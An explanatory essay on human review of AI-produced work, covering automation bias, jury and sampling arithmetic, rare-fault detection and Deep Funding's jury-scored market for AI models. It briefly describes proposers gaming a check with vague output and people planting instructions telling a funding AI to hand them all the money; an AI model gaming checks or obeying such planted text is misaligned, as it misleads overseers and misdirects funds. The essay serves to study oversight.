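# Human review of AI-produced work as a final check

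## What it means for people to make the final check

In human review of AI-produced work, an AI system drafts, proposes or builds something and a person decides whether it can be used. Hospitals, software projects and social networks all use versions of this process. They differ in what reviewers see, how much time they have and what happens if they reject the work, but a few terms apply to all of them, and an invented example can introduce those terms.

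Suppose a town museum owns 3,000 old photographs without captions. An AI system writes the captions, and an archivist reads each one before it goes on the museum's website. The AI system is the *proposer*, the party that submits work for judgement. A volunteer who wrote captions by hand, or pasted them from a chatbot, would also be a proposer. The archivist is the *reviewer*, a person whose verdict affects whether the museum uses the work. Hers is the *final check* because she can stop a caption and nobody looks at it after her. She makes a *wrong acceptance* if she approves a caption that dates a picture of a bridge to 1913 when the bridge didn't open until 1931. She makes a *wrong rejection* if she rejects a correct caption because she misremembers the street. The *base rate* is the share of captions that are bad before she reads any of them, and she doesn't know it.

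The museum could organise the check differently. Three archivists could read each caption separately, and the museum could publish it if at least two approve. They would then be a *jury*, a group of reviewers whose separate judgements are combined by a fixed rule. Or one archivist could study sixty captions closely and judge the batch by them, which is a *spot check*. Software could also judge the captions. A script that rejects any date after the photographer's death is an *automated judge*, and so is a second language model that scores each caption for accuracy (a *language-model judge*). With any kind of check, a proposer may learn what gets approved. Captions with no dates or names are hard to fault but nearly useless, and producing them to win approval is *gaming the check*.

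### Judging work and producing it

All of this makes sense only if judging a piece of work takes less effort than producing it. Otherwise, the archivist might as well write the captions herself. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, makes the same assumption when he proposes that a few human jurors steer many competing AI models.

The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, uses sudoku as an example of a task that is easier to check than to do. Solving a puzzle means trying many candidates against the constraints, while checking a completed grid only means looking for repeated digits in its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, no matter who filled it in or how persuasive they are. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, and checking someone else's data-processing code often takes about as long as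 writing it. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years.

A long report with sources belongs at that far end. A language model can produce forty pages with 120 references in minutes. A reviewer who spends fifteen minutes on each reference, checking whether it supports the sentence it is attached to, needs thirty hours. Reading the forty pages takes perhaps two hours and shows whether the report is clear and consistent. A reviewer who has only read the report can easily believe they have checked it.

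The economist Tom Cunningham, in *LLM verification* (2025), sorts tasks by what determines the right answer. People can easily verify whether a joke is funny or an image looks good, because human judgement is itself the standard. Facts about the world outside the text are hard to verify, so he expects people to rely more on the reputation of whoever supplied the work. An unqualified outsider can get a breakthrough in mathematics verified, but he notes that this has historically been much harder in economics.

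Checking can be made easier, though. Wei points out that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and that good test cases greatly reduce how much of a program a reviewer has to read. Sometimes the proposer can supply what the reviewer needs. For example, nobody has a practical way to confirm from the product of two very large primes alone that it has exactly two prime factors, but a computer can confirm it in a moment if it is also given the primes. A reviewer can therefore make it a rule to send back any work that arrives without the means of checking it, such as a report that doesn't include the supporting passage beside each reference. Some good work will be sent back under this rule, but that may be acceptable.

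One of Wei's examples is that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works. This holds for whether the pictures load, but not for whether the site leaks passwords after some rare sequence of inputs. A careless or hostile programmer needs to leave only one hole, so the reviewer has to worry about every sequence. Confirming a hole is usually easy once somebody points to it, but confirming and repairing many holes does not show that none is left, and a final check is supposed to establish that nothing is wrong.

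Wei then proposes a "verifier's law", which states that the ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. This is an unproven conjecture based on the record of AI benchmarks. If it is roughly right, AI systems would improve fastest at work that is easy to check, where software can often do the checking, and the work left for people to judge would tend to be harder to check.

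### Three places for a person

In the museum as first described, the archivist approves every caption. This takes her 100 hours if she spends two minutes on each. If she fetches the file on each photograph and spends twenty minutes, it takes 1,000 hours, about half a year of full-time work, so she will be under steady pressure to spend only two. Review time also grows with the proposer's output, which an AI system can increase at very little expense.

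Checking a sample breaks that link. Sixty captions at twenty minutes each take twenty hours whether the museum owns 3,000 photographs or 30,000. The archivist can afford to be thorough, and in exchange the other 2,940 captions go up without anyone having read them. (How much sixty readings reveal about the rest is a matter of arithmetic.)

The museum could also publish every caption and have her rule only when a visitor disputes one. If few visitors complain, this takes the least of her time. However, it relies on visitors to notice errors, and a wrong caption that no visitor recognises as wrong stays up for good. She also comes to each dispute without having followed the work that led to it. In *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on industrial control rooms, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) observed that operators running a plant by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour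 before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone called in only when something has gone wrong doesn't have that time to prepare.

Practitioners have their own labels for roughly these positions. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) describe a person who approves each decision as *in* the loop, one who handles exceptions as *on* the loop, and one who reviews aggregate performance as *over* the loop.

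Watching a system's behaviour over time can reveal faults that approving every item misses, so approval of every item is not necessarily the strictest of the three. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting the AI-written report on one patient, from systemic oversight, in which someone watches the system's behaviour over days or weeks. A system that treats one group of patients worse than another may produce no single report that looks wrong, and a radiologist who approves reports one at a time could go on approving them for years.

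### Catching errors and keeping authority

A person may be given the final check to detect bad work, and also to keep the decision with people, whether or not they are better at detecting it. Policy documents and research papers often fail to distinguish between these two reasons.

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as deliberate activity to mitigate risk, and they measure its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that measure, a reviewer whose presence never reduces harm is ineffective. The World Health Organization's principle of human autonomy, as *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) quotes it, has no such condition: "the final decision should remain with humans". Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads it, requires that a person be able to override a high-risk system, not merely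 be present. Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that people would remain in automated plants partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without them.

A patient's consent to surgery shows how different detecting faults can be from having the authority to decide. The surgeon is a much better judge of whether the operation is wise, yet hardly anyone concludes that the patient's signature is pointless. Similarly, if software beats human reviewers at spotting faults in a trial, the result is evidence about detection and leaves open who should decide. Even if the reviewers won, the result would not show that they are entitled to decide on behalf of everyone affected. Those who want people to keep authority need a separate argument that an error rate would not refute, for instance that somebody must answer for the decision, or that a society should not give up the power to change course.

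A reviewer who can detect almost nothing serves neither purpose of the final check, catching errors or keeping decisions under human authority. Such a reviewer is only signing, and a person is no longer making the decision, whatever the procedure says. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which an organisation makes its overseers responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do it, and the overseers become scapegoats when harm occurs.

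### Automation bias

The best-studied way that reviewers end up merely signing is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what the machine doesn't flag, when other evidence points elsewhere. The archivist shows this bias if she accepts 1913 as the date even though the photograph shows a 1931 date stone on the bridge. She also shows it if she starts reading only the captions that the software highlights as doubtful.

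The research began in cockpits and control rooms. Bainbridge's paper laid out most of the problem. She wrote that designers automated what they could and left the operator with the rest, chiefly watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed. Vigilance studies had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a written log did not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over was also hard, because skills fade without use. She suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations would lack that experience.

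Bainbridge argued that the operator who monitors an automated system has been given "an impossible task". A company installs the computer because it does the work better than the operator, and then asks the operator to make sure that it is working well. The operator cannot follow the computer's calculations in real time and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. But if the company turned to a computer because human judgement was inadequate for the task, it is unclear why the operator's judgement of the results should be trusted.

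Not all of this applies to people reading documents. The half-hour limit was found in people watching for rare signals, and it may not hold in the same form for an archivist, who sets her own pace and always has something in front of her. She still fully faces the problem of judging a performer better than herself.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies of automation bias and of complacency, which is roughly the failure to watch an automatic system closely enough. Researchers had mostly treated the two separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey explained both in terms of attention. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and the manual ones competed with the automated one for their attention, as happens to most people whose job includes approving something.

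The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest official statement of what is currently known. More than thirty countries and international organisations nominated advisers to help guide it. It finds that automation bias persists with new AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and that how strong and lasting the bias is appears to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. One of its main pieces of evidence is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. The effect of effort is more useful to anyone designing a check, because the designer controls how much work a correction takes.

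The report also describes a clinical study in which doctors' ability to find tumours without AI help was about 6% lower after they had worked with AI for three months. This loss of skill differs from automation bias and is close to what Bainbridge predicted. It is only one study, and Bengio and colleagues call for more before anyone relies on such results. The remedies they list include giving users accurate expectations of how a system performs, making them think slowly before they answer, and running "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests its staff for over-reliance. They add that how well these measures work depends heavily on the setting, and that people often hand work to AI systems because it is convenient.

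### What a reviewer needs

For a check to be effective, the reviewer must be able to judge the work, have enough time and information to do so, be independent of the proposer, and have the power to refuse. Most of these requirements follow from the preconditions that Gaube and colleagues set out. In their account, overseers must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They must also be able to act, which takes skill, willingness and authority, and the action must be feasible in the circumstances.

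To check AI-produced work, a reviewer needs to know the subject and how the AI tends to go wrong, which may differ from how a person would. Reviewers need practice to maintain this ability. An archivist who has not dated a photograph herself for five years is less able to check the AI's dates than she once was, and her employer can't tell this from her job title.

The twenty minutes and the file on each photograph represent the time and information a reviewer needs. An expert with only two minutes and the caption can catch absurd errors but little else.

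Gaube and colleagues don't list independence separately, but it deserves its own entry. The reviewer has to be able to reach a view without relying on the proposer. If the archivist reads the caption before she looks at the picture, she may anchor on that first suggestion, a mental shortcut that Bengio and colleagues describe. If the same AI system also summarises the museum's files for her, its misreading of a file can appear in both the caption and the evidence she checks it against. Pay matters too, and Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI output quickly.

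A reviewer's power to refuse work depends on the consequences of refusing as well as on having a way to do it. Gaube and colleagues treat the expense, delay and damage to reputation that an intervention would cause as part of whether it is feasible. Suppose the museum has announced that the photographs go online on Friday, and on Wednesday the archivist finds that one caption in ten is wrong. She has the right to reject the batch, but whether she does will depend on the consequences for her and for the Friday release.

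## How much protection reviewers, juries and samples give

Even a capable archivist with enough time and the power to refuse will let some bad captions through. How many depends on how often she catches a bad one, how often she wrongly rejects a good one, and how many were bad to begin with.

### The base rate

Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of bad items and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. If she reviews 1,000 items and 5% are bad, she accepts 15 of the 50 bad items and 855 of the 950 good ones, so 1.7% of the items she accepts are bad. If 40% are bad, then with the same error rates she accepts 120 bad items and 540 good ones, so 18% of the items she accepts are bad.

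| Base rate | Bad items caught | Bad items accepted | Good items rejected | Bad share of accepted work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 3 | 99 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 35 | 15 | 95 | 1.7% |
| 20% | 140 | 60 | 80 | 7.7% |
| 40% | 280 | 120 | 60 | 18% |

A reviewer who accepts 30% of bad items and 90% of good ones divides the ratio of bad items to good by three. If 5% of the items are bad, the ratio falls from 1:19 to 1:57. If 40% are bad, it falls from 2:3 to 2:9, and she would have to catch 97.6% of the bad items to bring it down to 1:57. A check that worked well while a few careful volunteers wrote the captions can therefore fail once people start pasting them from chatbots, even though the reviewer hasn't changed.

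At a base rate of 5%, the reviewer rejects 130 items and 95 of them are good, so proposers who complain about her are usually right. This may put pressure on her to be more lenient, although she is doing the job as well as she did at 40%, where only 60 of her 340 rejections are mistakes. Resubmission also weakens the check. If a proposer can send a rejected item back unchanged and get a fresh reviewer each time, a bad item's chance of acceptance rises from 30% to 66% within three attempts.

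### Juries

The obvious remedy is to add reviewers. The *Essay on the Application of Analysis to the Probability of Majority Decisions*, published in 1785 by the French mathematician Condorcet, contains the classic theorem about this. A jury decides by majority vote between two answers, one of them correct. Each juror has the same probability *p* of choosing correctly, and the jurors err independently, so one juror's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If *p* is above one half, a larger jury (keeping the number odd to avoid ties) is more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows. If *p* is below one half, a larger jury is less likely to be right.

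If three jurors are each independently right 70% of the time, all three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78% of the time. With eleven such jurors, the majority is right 92% of the time. If each juror is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time with three jurors and 25% with eleven.

A reviewer can be right most of the time and still catch fewer than half of the bad items. For example, a reviewer might accept 90% of good captions but catch only 40% of bad ones, because the errors are subtle. If 5% of the captions in a batch are bad, she is right 87.5% of the time. But because she catches fewer than half of the bad captions, a majority vote of three such reviewers would catch fewer of them than one reviewer alone.

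If any one of the three reviewers can reject a caption, rather than a majority, they catch 78% of the bad captions but also reject 27% of the good ones. An organisation has to choose between the rules by deciding which error would do it more harm. Majority voting is a poor default when the faults are hard to see.

Independence is the harder assumption to satisfy. Suppose the archivists all read the same AI summary of the museum's files. The summary is misleading on one caption in five, and they all get those captions wrong. On the other captions, each archivist is independently right 87.5% of the time. Each is still right 70% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.875), but a majority of three is now right only 77% of the time, and a majority of eleven 80%. A jury of a thousand would also reach 80%, since it can't be right when the summary has misled everyone.

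A shared aid can make a jury less accurate even when it makes every juror more accurate. Suppose an improved summary misleads all the archivists on 15% of captions and lets each of them judge the rest with 94% accuracy. Anyone who tested the archivists individually would see their accuracy rise from 70% to 80% and would probably recommend the summary. But a majority vote of eleven archivists using it would be right 85% of the time, compared with 92% for eleven working independently without it.

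Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that the two premises of most jury theorems, jurors' independence and their competence, are in fundamental tension. In their view, the conclusion that huge groups are infallible rests on unjustified premises. Training and shared evidence make people competent but also lead them to make the same mistakes. A shared political outlook can do this too, which is why Community Notes, the system for adding context to posts on the social network X, looks for agreement among raters who usually disagree.

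Reviewers can also fail together because some faults are hard for everyone to spot. In the study *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI system read each mammogram first and a person read it second. The AI had also missed 32 of the 45 cancers that the second readers missed. Most of the missed lesions were small or subtle, so the overlap doesn't prove that the people were following the AI. Multiplying the two miss rates as if they were independent could still make the pair look safer than it was.

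### Samples

A spot check looks at fewer items, and the question is what a clean result is worth. Let *r* be the share of items with a fault, *d* the chance that the reviewer detects a fault in an item she examines, and *n* the number of items she samples at random. Each sampled item has probability *rd* of being faulty and getting caught. The chance that she finds at least one fault is therefore

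1 − (1 − *rd*)^*n*

If 1% of items are faulty and a reviewer detects 70% of the faults in the items she examines, her chance of finding at least one fault in a sample of 100 is 1 − 0.993^100, or about 50%. To raise that chance to 95%, she would need to examine 427 items.

The archivist learns about as much about the error rate from checking sixty captions whether the batch has 3,000 photographs or 30,000, because batch size hardly matters when the sample is a small part of it. If one caption in ten is wrong, she has a 99% chance of finding at least one error in sixty careful readings, assuming the same detection rate. If one in a hundred is wrong, the chance is 34%. If she finds none, the error rate could still be about 7%, since at that rate she would find no errors one time in twenty. In a batch of 3,000, that would put about 200 wrong captions on the museum's website.

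Finding one fault in a sample doesn't remove the others from the batch. At a fault rate of 1%, thirty of the museum's 3,000 captions are wrong, and a sample of 100 contains one of them on average. If the archivist corrects that caption and publishes the rest, twenty-nine wrong captions remain. The sample protects the museum only if a bad result changes what happens to the whole batch, for instance if she sends all of it back. Sampling also gives almost no protection against a single disastrous item. If one of the 3,000 captions libels a living person, checking a sample of 100 has about a 2% chance of catching it.

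### Deterrence

A spot check can also discourage people from submitting bad work in the first place. Let *G* be what a proposer gains by cutting corners when nobody notices, and *P* what the proposer loses if caught. The museum samples a share *s* of submissions, so it catches a bad one with probability *sd*. On average, cheating doesn't pay when

*s* × *d* × *P* > (1 − *s* × *d*) × *G*

If the museum samples 5% of submissions and detects 70% of the faults in them, it catches 3.5% of bad work, so the penalty must be about 28 times the gain (0.965 ÷ 0.035) to deter shortcuts. A contractor who saves $10 by not looking up a date would have to risk losing about $280. The multiple falls to about six if the museum samples 20% of submissions, and to less than one half if it checks all of them.

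An employee or a contractor with a reputation can easily lose 28 times what one skipped caption is worth. An anonymous proposer who can return tomorrow under a new name can lose only the rejected item. This is a serious difficulty for an *open market for contributions*, where anyone may submit work and reward or influence depends on how it is judged. When *P* is zero, the left side of the inequality is zero, and the proposer gains by cheating unless the check catches every bad submission. Only the expense of producing the work still discourages the proposer, and AI systems have made that very small. Someone who submits 1,000 bad items to a 5% spot check can expect about 965 to get through.

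The organiser could demand a deposit and keep it if the work turns out to be bad. But a deposit of 28 times the gain would keep out many honest people and sometimes punish those who pay it. If reviewers wrongly reject 10% of good work, one honest submission in 200 loses its deposit, an average loss of about 14% of the gain per submission. Cancelling everything an account has submitted is easier to administer, but it only works where new accounts are hard to get. The organiser could also pay for measured quality, as Deep Funding does by rewarding submitted AI models according to how well they match human jurors' judgements.

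All of this assumes that the proposer knows the work is bad. Many people who submit AI-produced work haven't noticed its errors, and a penalty can influence them only by making them check more carefully before they submit.

### When faults are rare

In experiments, the detection rate falls as faults become rarer, although the calculations so far used a fixed rate for each reviewer. Psychologists call this decline the *low-prevalence effect* and have studied it mainly in visual search, where a person looks for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image.

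Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, reported that people missed 11% of targets when they appeared on 44% of trials, 25% when they appeared on 10%, and 52% when they appeared on 1%. Nobody has shown that these figures hold for reviewing documents, but if they did, improvements in AI would protect people less than expected. Cutting the fault rate from 10% to 1% would reduce the faults in 1,000 items from 100 to ten, but reviewers would still miss about five, compared with 25 before.

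Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of fourteen radiologists over nine months. Cancers still made up only about 1% of the scans, up from about 0.3%, and the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted ones. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 scans in a laboratory session of about three hours, where half the scans showed cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the fifteen cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

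The two settings differed in more than prevalence, because the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was an experiment. Evans and colleagues reply that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients appeared to be real. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because there were only fifty cancers, but a lack of skill is unlikely to explain it, since the same practice's radiologists did much better on the same scans in the laboratory.

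Reviewers' chance of catching a fault may depend on how rare that kind of fault is. In the smartphone game Airport Scanner, players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The Association for Psychological Science reports in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* that players spotted those 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Similarly, a reviewer who regularly finds clumsy sentences in AI-written reports could still miss the one invented court case.

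Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that many misses were hasty responses, which people fixed when they could correct their last answer. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, point out that this option didn't help in harder searches. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses mainly to wandering attention, based on an experiment with 60 participants.

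*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is the largest synthesis of the evidence, combining 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It tested whether people miss more targets when targets are rare because they become worse at telling them from everything else or because they become more reluctant to say that a target is there. Rarity greatly increased the reluctance (a standardised effect of 1.8, where 0.8 conventionally counts as large) but had no reliable effect on the ability. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, a sign of possible publication bias, so the true effect is probably smaller. The result still suggests that reviewers could catch some of the targets they miss by being more suspicious, although they would also make more wrong rejections.

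Reviewing a caption involves both searching for errors and classifying what one finds, and rarity can affect classification in the opposite way from search. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted borderline cases without learning whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people widened it to include more cases. A reviewer of nearly faultless AI text who never learns whether her verdicts were right might therefore start rejecting good work, so the visual-search results should not be applied to documents without testing.

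### Planted test items

The most promising remedy is to plant items with known faults among the real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues tested this in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026). Students searched for a letter T among Ls, or for a T or an O among Ls and Qs. The researchers added 50 trials that always contained a target and measured performance only on the real trials. The detection rate rose from 68.0% to 75.6% in one experiment and from 68.7% to 74.4% in another. False alarms did not increase, but the students still missed about a quarter of the rare targets.

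When every planted target was of one type, people got no better at detecting the other type. Eye tracking suggested that this was because the planted items drew people's eyes towards shapes that resembled the planted type. If this carries over to documents, planting false dates among the captions would help the archivist catch false dates but not captions that misidentified people.

Becker and colleagues recommend telling people at once when they have missed a planted item, but Caruso and colleagues find that feedback after every trial makes the low-prevalence effect worse. These are compatible, because people who get feedback on every item mostly learn that there was nothing to find, while feedback on planted faults reminds them that faults occur.

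Planted items also take up time that a second reviewer could have used. Chen and Howe compared two arrangements. In one, two people searched each image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image and used the time saved to search extra images that always contained a target, which raised the share of images with targets from 4% to 44%. In their second experiment, which used more realistic images, planting increased both correct detections and false alarms, and searchers' ability to tell images with targets from those without was roughly unchanged. Chen and Howe could not recommend a clinical trial. Each experiment had only seven pairs of searchers, none of them described as radiologists, so the study doesn't rule out a modest advantage for either arrangement.

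Airports already use planted items on a large scale. Software projects pictures of weapons and bombs onto X-ray images of real luggage. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before they resume work if they miss too many. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the projected threats. But 51 screeners who rated a sample of the images judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, so screeners may have caught some of the threats by noticing that the images were fake.

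Planted items would still let an organisation measure the detection rate that all the formulas above require, even if they did nothing for vigilance, and Evans and colleagues suggest using inserted cases as a routine audit. If the organisation plants good items as well as bad ones, it can also estimate its base rate. Suppose planted captions show that the archivist catches 70% of bad ones and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, and she rejects 13% of the real captions. Then about 5% of the real captions are bad, since (0.13 − 0.10) ÷ (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.05. This estimate is sensitive to the rate at which she wrongly rejects good captions. If that rate is 8% instead of 10%, the same 13% implies a base rate of about 8%, so the museum would need to plant a lot of good captions before relying on the answer.

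## Human jurors choosing among competing AI models in Deep Funding

An organisation can also use a small sample of careful judgements to choose among competing AI systems. Suppose five systems each caption all 3,000 of the museum's photographs, and the archivist writes her own captions for sixty of them. The museum then publishes the full set from the system that came closest to hers, even though she hasn't read most of those captions.

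Deep Funding applies this idea to dividing money among open-source software projects. Ethereum relies directly on a few dozen programs, which rely on thousands of others, and nobody knows them all well enough to decide what share of a grant each deserves. Deep Funding therefore lets anyone submit an AI model's estimate of the shares, and human jurors compare a few pairs of projects to determine which estimates count. Buterin put up about $200,000 to start it in late 2024.

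### Buterin's case against a single AI

In *From prediction markets to info finance* (November 2024), Buterin proposed starting from a question people want answered and designing a market that pays participants for answering it well. He called this *info finance*. It extends the prediction market, in which traders buy claims whose value depends on a later outcome. He described using such a market when a trusted panel is too slow and expensive to judge every case. Traders bet on what the panel would decide about each case, the panel decides only a few of them, and those decisions settle the bets.

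Buterin's essay *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel* (February 2025) proposed that people make a small number of well-considered judgements and that AI systems do most of the work by extending them to a very large number of decisions. He hoped to keep power dispersed, as voting does, without requiring every voter to study every question. For that reason, he didn't want a single AI at the centre.

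He gave a security reason in a September 2025 post on X. If an AI hands out funding, he argued, people will plant instructions in anything it might read, telling it to give them all the money. He preferred an open market where anyone can contribute a model and anyone can trigger a spot check, which a human jury decides. The models would differ, so a trick that fooled one might not fool the rest, and competitors would have a financial reason to look for each other's mistakes.

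Both advantages depend on how the proposers work. If most of them use the same two or three language models to read the same project descriptions, one instruction planted in those descriptions could distort most of the submissions. A competitor who notices the distortion profits only if the jurors' answers eventually expose it.

### Distilled human judgement, step by step

Buterin calls the mechanism *distilled human judgement*. It begins with a long list of questions, such as what share of the credit for Ethereum each of several thousand projects deserves. Jurors answer only a few. They decide which of two projects contributed more and by what multiple, which people find easier than naming a percentage. Anyone may submit a full list of shares, produced by an AI model, a person or both together. Submitters don't know which pairs the jurors will compare, so they have to take care over the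 whole list.

The organisers then score each list against the jurors' answers. Suppose a list gives project A the share *x*_A and project B the share *x*_B, and a juror judged B to be worth *r* times as much as A. The list's penalty is the sum, over all the jurors' answers, of

(log *x*_B − log *x*_A − log *r*)²

Because the rule uses logarithms, a list that doubles the juror's ratio gets the same penalty as one that halves it. Suppose the juror said B is worth five times as much as A. A list that implies a ratio of 3 gets a penalty of (log 3 − log 5)², or 0.26 with natural logarithms. A list that implies 10 gets (log 10 − log 5)², or 0.48. A list that reverses the order, making A worth five times as much as B, gets a much larger penalty of 10.4.

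The organisers can combine the lists in a weighted average instead of picking a single winner, because the average may fit the jurors' answers better than any one list. Suppose the list implying a ratio of 3 gives A 10% and B 30%, and the list implying 10 gives them 5% and 50%. Weighting the first list by 5/9 and the second by 4/9 gives A 7.8% and B 38.9%, which matches the juror's ratio of 5 exactly. With many answers to match, no average will fit perfectly, but a computer can find the one with the smallest total penalty. Each proposer's share of the reward equals their list's weight, here about 56% and 44%.

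The blend is meant to stop people from earning more by submitting duplicates. In a contest with prizes for the top five entries, someone with one good list could enter it under five names. In a blend, five identical copies can't fit the jurors' answers any better than one, so together they earn what one would have earned. Near-copies are a harder problem. Someone who submits fifty slightly different lists has fifty chances to match chance patterns in the jurors' answers, and if there are few answers, the best-fitting blend will partly reward those matches.

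The mechanism can also let anyone who suspects an answer is wrong challenge it by putting up a stake, and the jury then examines that answer. The challenger wins money if the jury agrees and loses the stake if it doesn't. This directs the jury's limited time towards suspicious answers, but it requires someone who notices the problem and has money to risk.

### The pilot's jurors

Between December 2024 and March 2025, 51 jurors made 611 comparisons. Thirty of them compared 35 projects that Ethereum relies on directly, and the other 21 compared 144 more varied projects further down the dependency chain. Exactly two jurors judged each of 60 pairs of direct dependencies, and they chose the same project in 63% of those pairs. For the more varied projects, the two jurors agreed on 89% of 28 such pairs.

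With only sixty pairs, the true rate of agreement between jurors on the direct dependencies could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 74%, so they may have agreed only slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance.

The designers had disagreed about how long jurors should think about each pair, with suggestions ranging from five seconds to ten minutes. The median was 2.8 minutes for direct dependencies and 1.3 minutes for the others. Longer thought brought no clear benefit. On direct dependencies, jurors who took longer rarely gave very different assessments, and the differences that did appear had no consistent direction. On the more varied projects, the juror who took longer usually gave a smaller multiple but rarely chose a different project. These times are approximate because they were measured from one vote to the next and include typing. There were also no correct answers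 to compare the votes with, so it is unknown whether slower jurors were right more often.

The rate at which jurors agree can't by itself distinguish a knowledgeable jury from one with a common misconception. Suppose one project in each pair really is more valuable, and each juror independently picks it with probability *p*. Two jurors then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This comes to 63% if each juror is right about three quarters of the time, and also if each is wrong that often.

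Allan Niemerg, who later rebuilt the jurors' software, gives a less encouraging account of the same phase in *Lessons from Building Verdict*. He counts about 650 comparisons from 45 jurors over roughly nine months. Jurors disagreed 40% of the time about which project should rank higher. The median multiple they stated was 5, but the set of shares that best reconciled all their answers implied a median ratio of only 1.8. Niemerg concludes that jurors overstated differences by a factor of about three.

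Much of that gap could come from disagreement among the jurors. If every juror stated a multiple of 5 and 72% of them put the same project first, two jurors would disagree 40% of the time. The ratio with the smallest total penalty would then be about 2, because answers favoring opposite projects partly cancel out. The jurors may therefore have exaggerated far less than the gap between 5 and 1.8 suggests.

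Niemerg also writes that the comparisons further down the chain "largely failed", although they produced the 89% agreement. The lists mixed essential components with build tools and formatting packages. Jurors could easily agree that a cryptographic library matters more than a program for tidying up code, but this did little to help divide money among the libraries that matter.

A single extreme answer could have a large effect. One juror rated Solidity, the main language for writing Ethereum programs, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for working in it. Under the squared rule, a list that implied a ratio of 5 for that pair would get a penalty of 28, over a hundred times the 0.26 in the earlier example. After Niemerg reconciled the answer with all the others, Solidity received roughly a quarter of the funding. The software could not show the juror this consequence.

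### What the models could learn

The pilot's contest for model builders eventually covered 45 code repositories. The organisers offered $30,000 in prizes, according to the opening post of *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, and required a write-up from anyone who wanted a share.

One entry shows how inconsistent the jurors' comparisons were. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, duemelin ignored all outside data and had a computer search for the 45 shares that best fitted 374 of the comparisons. The average penalty was still 4.22 per comparison, equivalent to missing the juror's ratio by a factor of nearly eight. Since the search directly minimised the penalty, no other list could have done much better on those answers. The remaining error came from jurors contradicting each other or themselves.

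When answers are this noisy, a high place on the leaderboard is weak evidence of a good model. One team wrote in the same thread that it joined with five hours left and took first place on the public leaderboard with a simple baseline, which it had also fitted to the public test answers. It found that the organisers had split some jurors' answers very unevenly between training and testing, despite promising a fixed ratio. Another entrant's neural network reached the provisional top ten but earned no points on the hidden answers.

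Still, one member of the committee that judged the write-ups was struck that a group of language models imitating jurors, built by the experienced participant David Gasquez, ranked very high without any training data. This may mean that language models can already predict roughly how Ethereum experts rate projects. The *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* reports that in a related contest to predict a different group's choices, the best of eleven models predicted the division of $1.5 million in grants with an error score of 0.016, compared with about 0.04 for random guessing. Neither result shows that the human choices were good.

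The organisers had announced that they would blend the most accurate lists and pay the proposers in proportion, but they used a single winning list to divide the money among the 45 repositories. The pilot therefore didn't show whether blending discourages duplicates in practice. Drips' *Ethereum Deep Funding*, which sets out the split, links the winning list to a file in Gasquez's analysis of the trial.

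### From a contest to a market

For the next stage, the organisers moved the main decision to a prediction market. Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta write in *Deep Funding* that builders in a contest had a reason to submit several models and collect prizes for whichever happened to be accurate. In the market, traders must put money on each prediction, and they can bet on the few projects they understand instead of submitting a complete list. Market prices set the shares, and the jurors' answers determine which traders profit.

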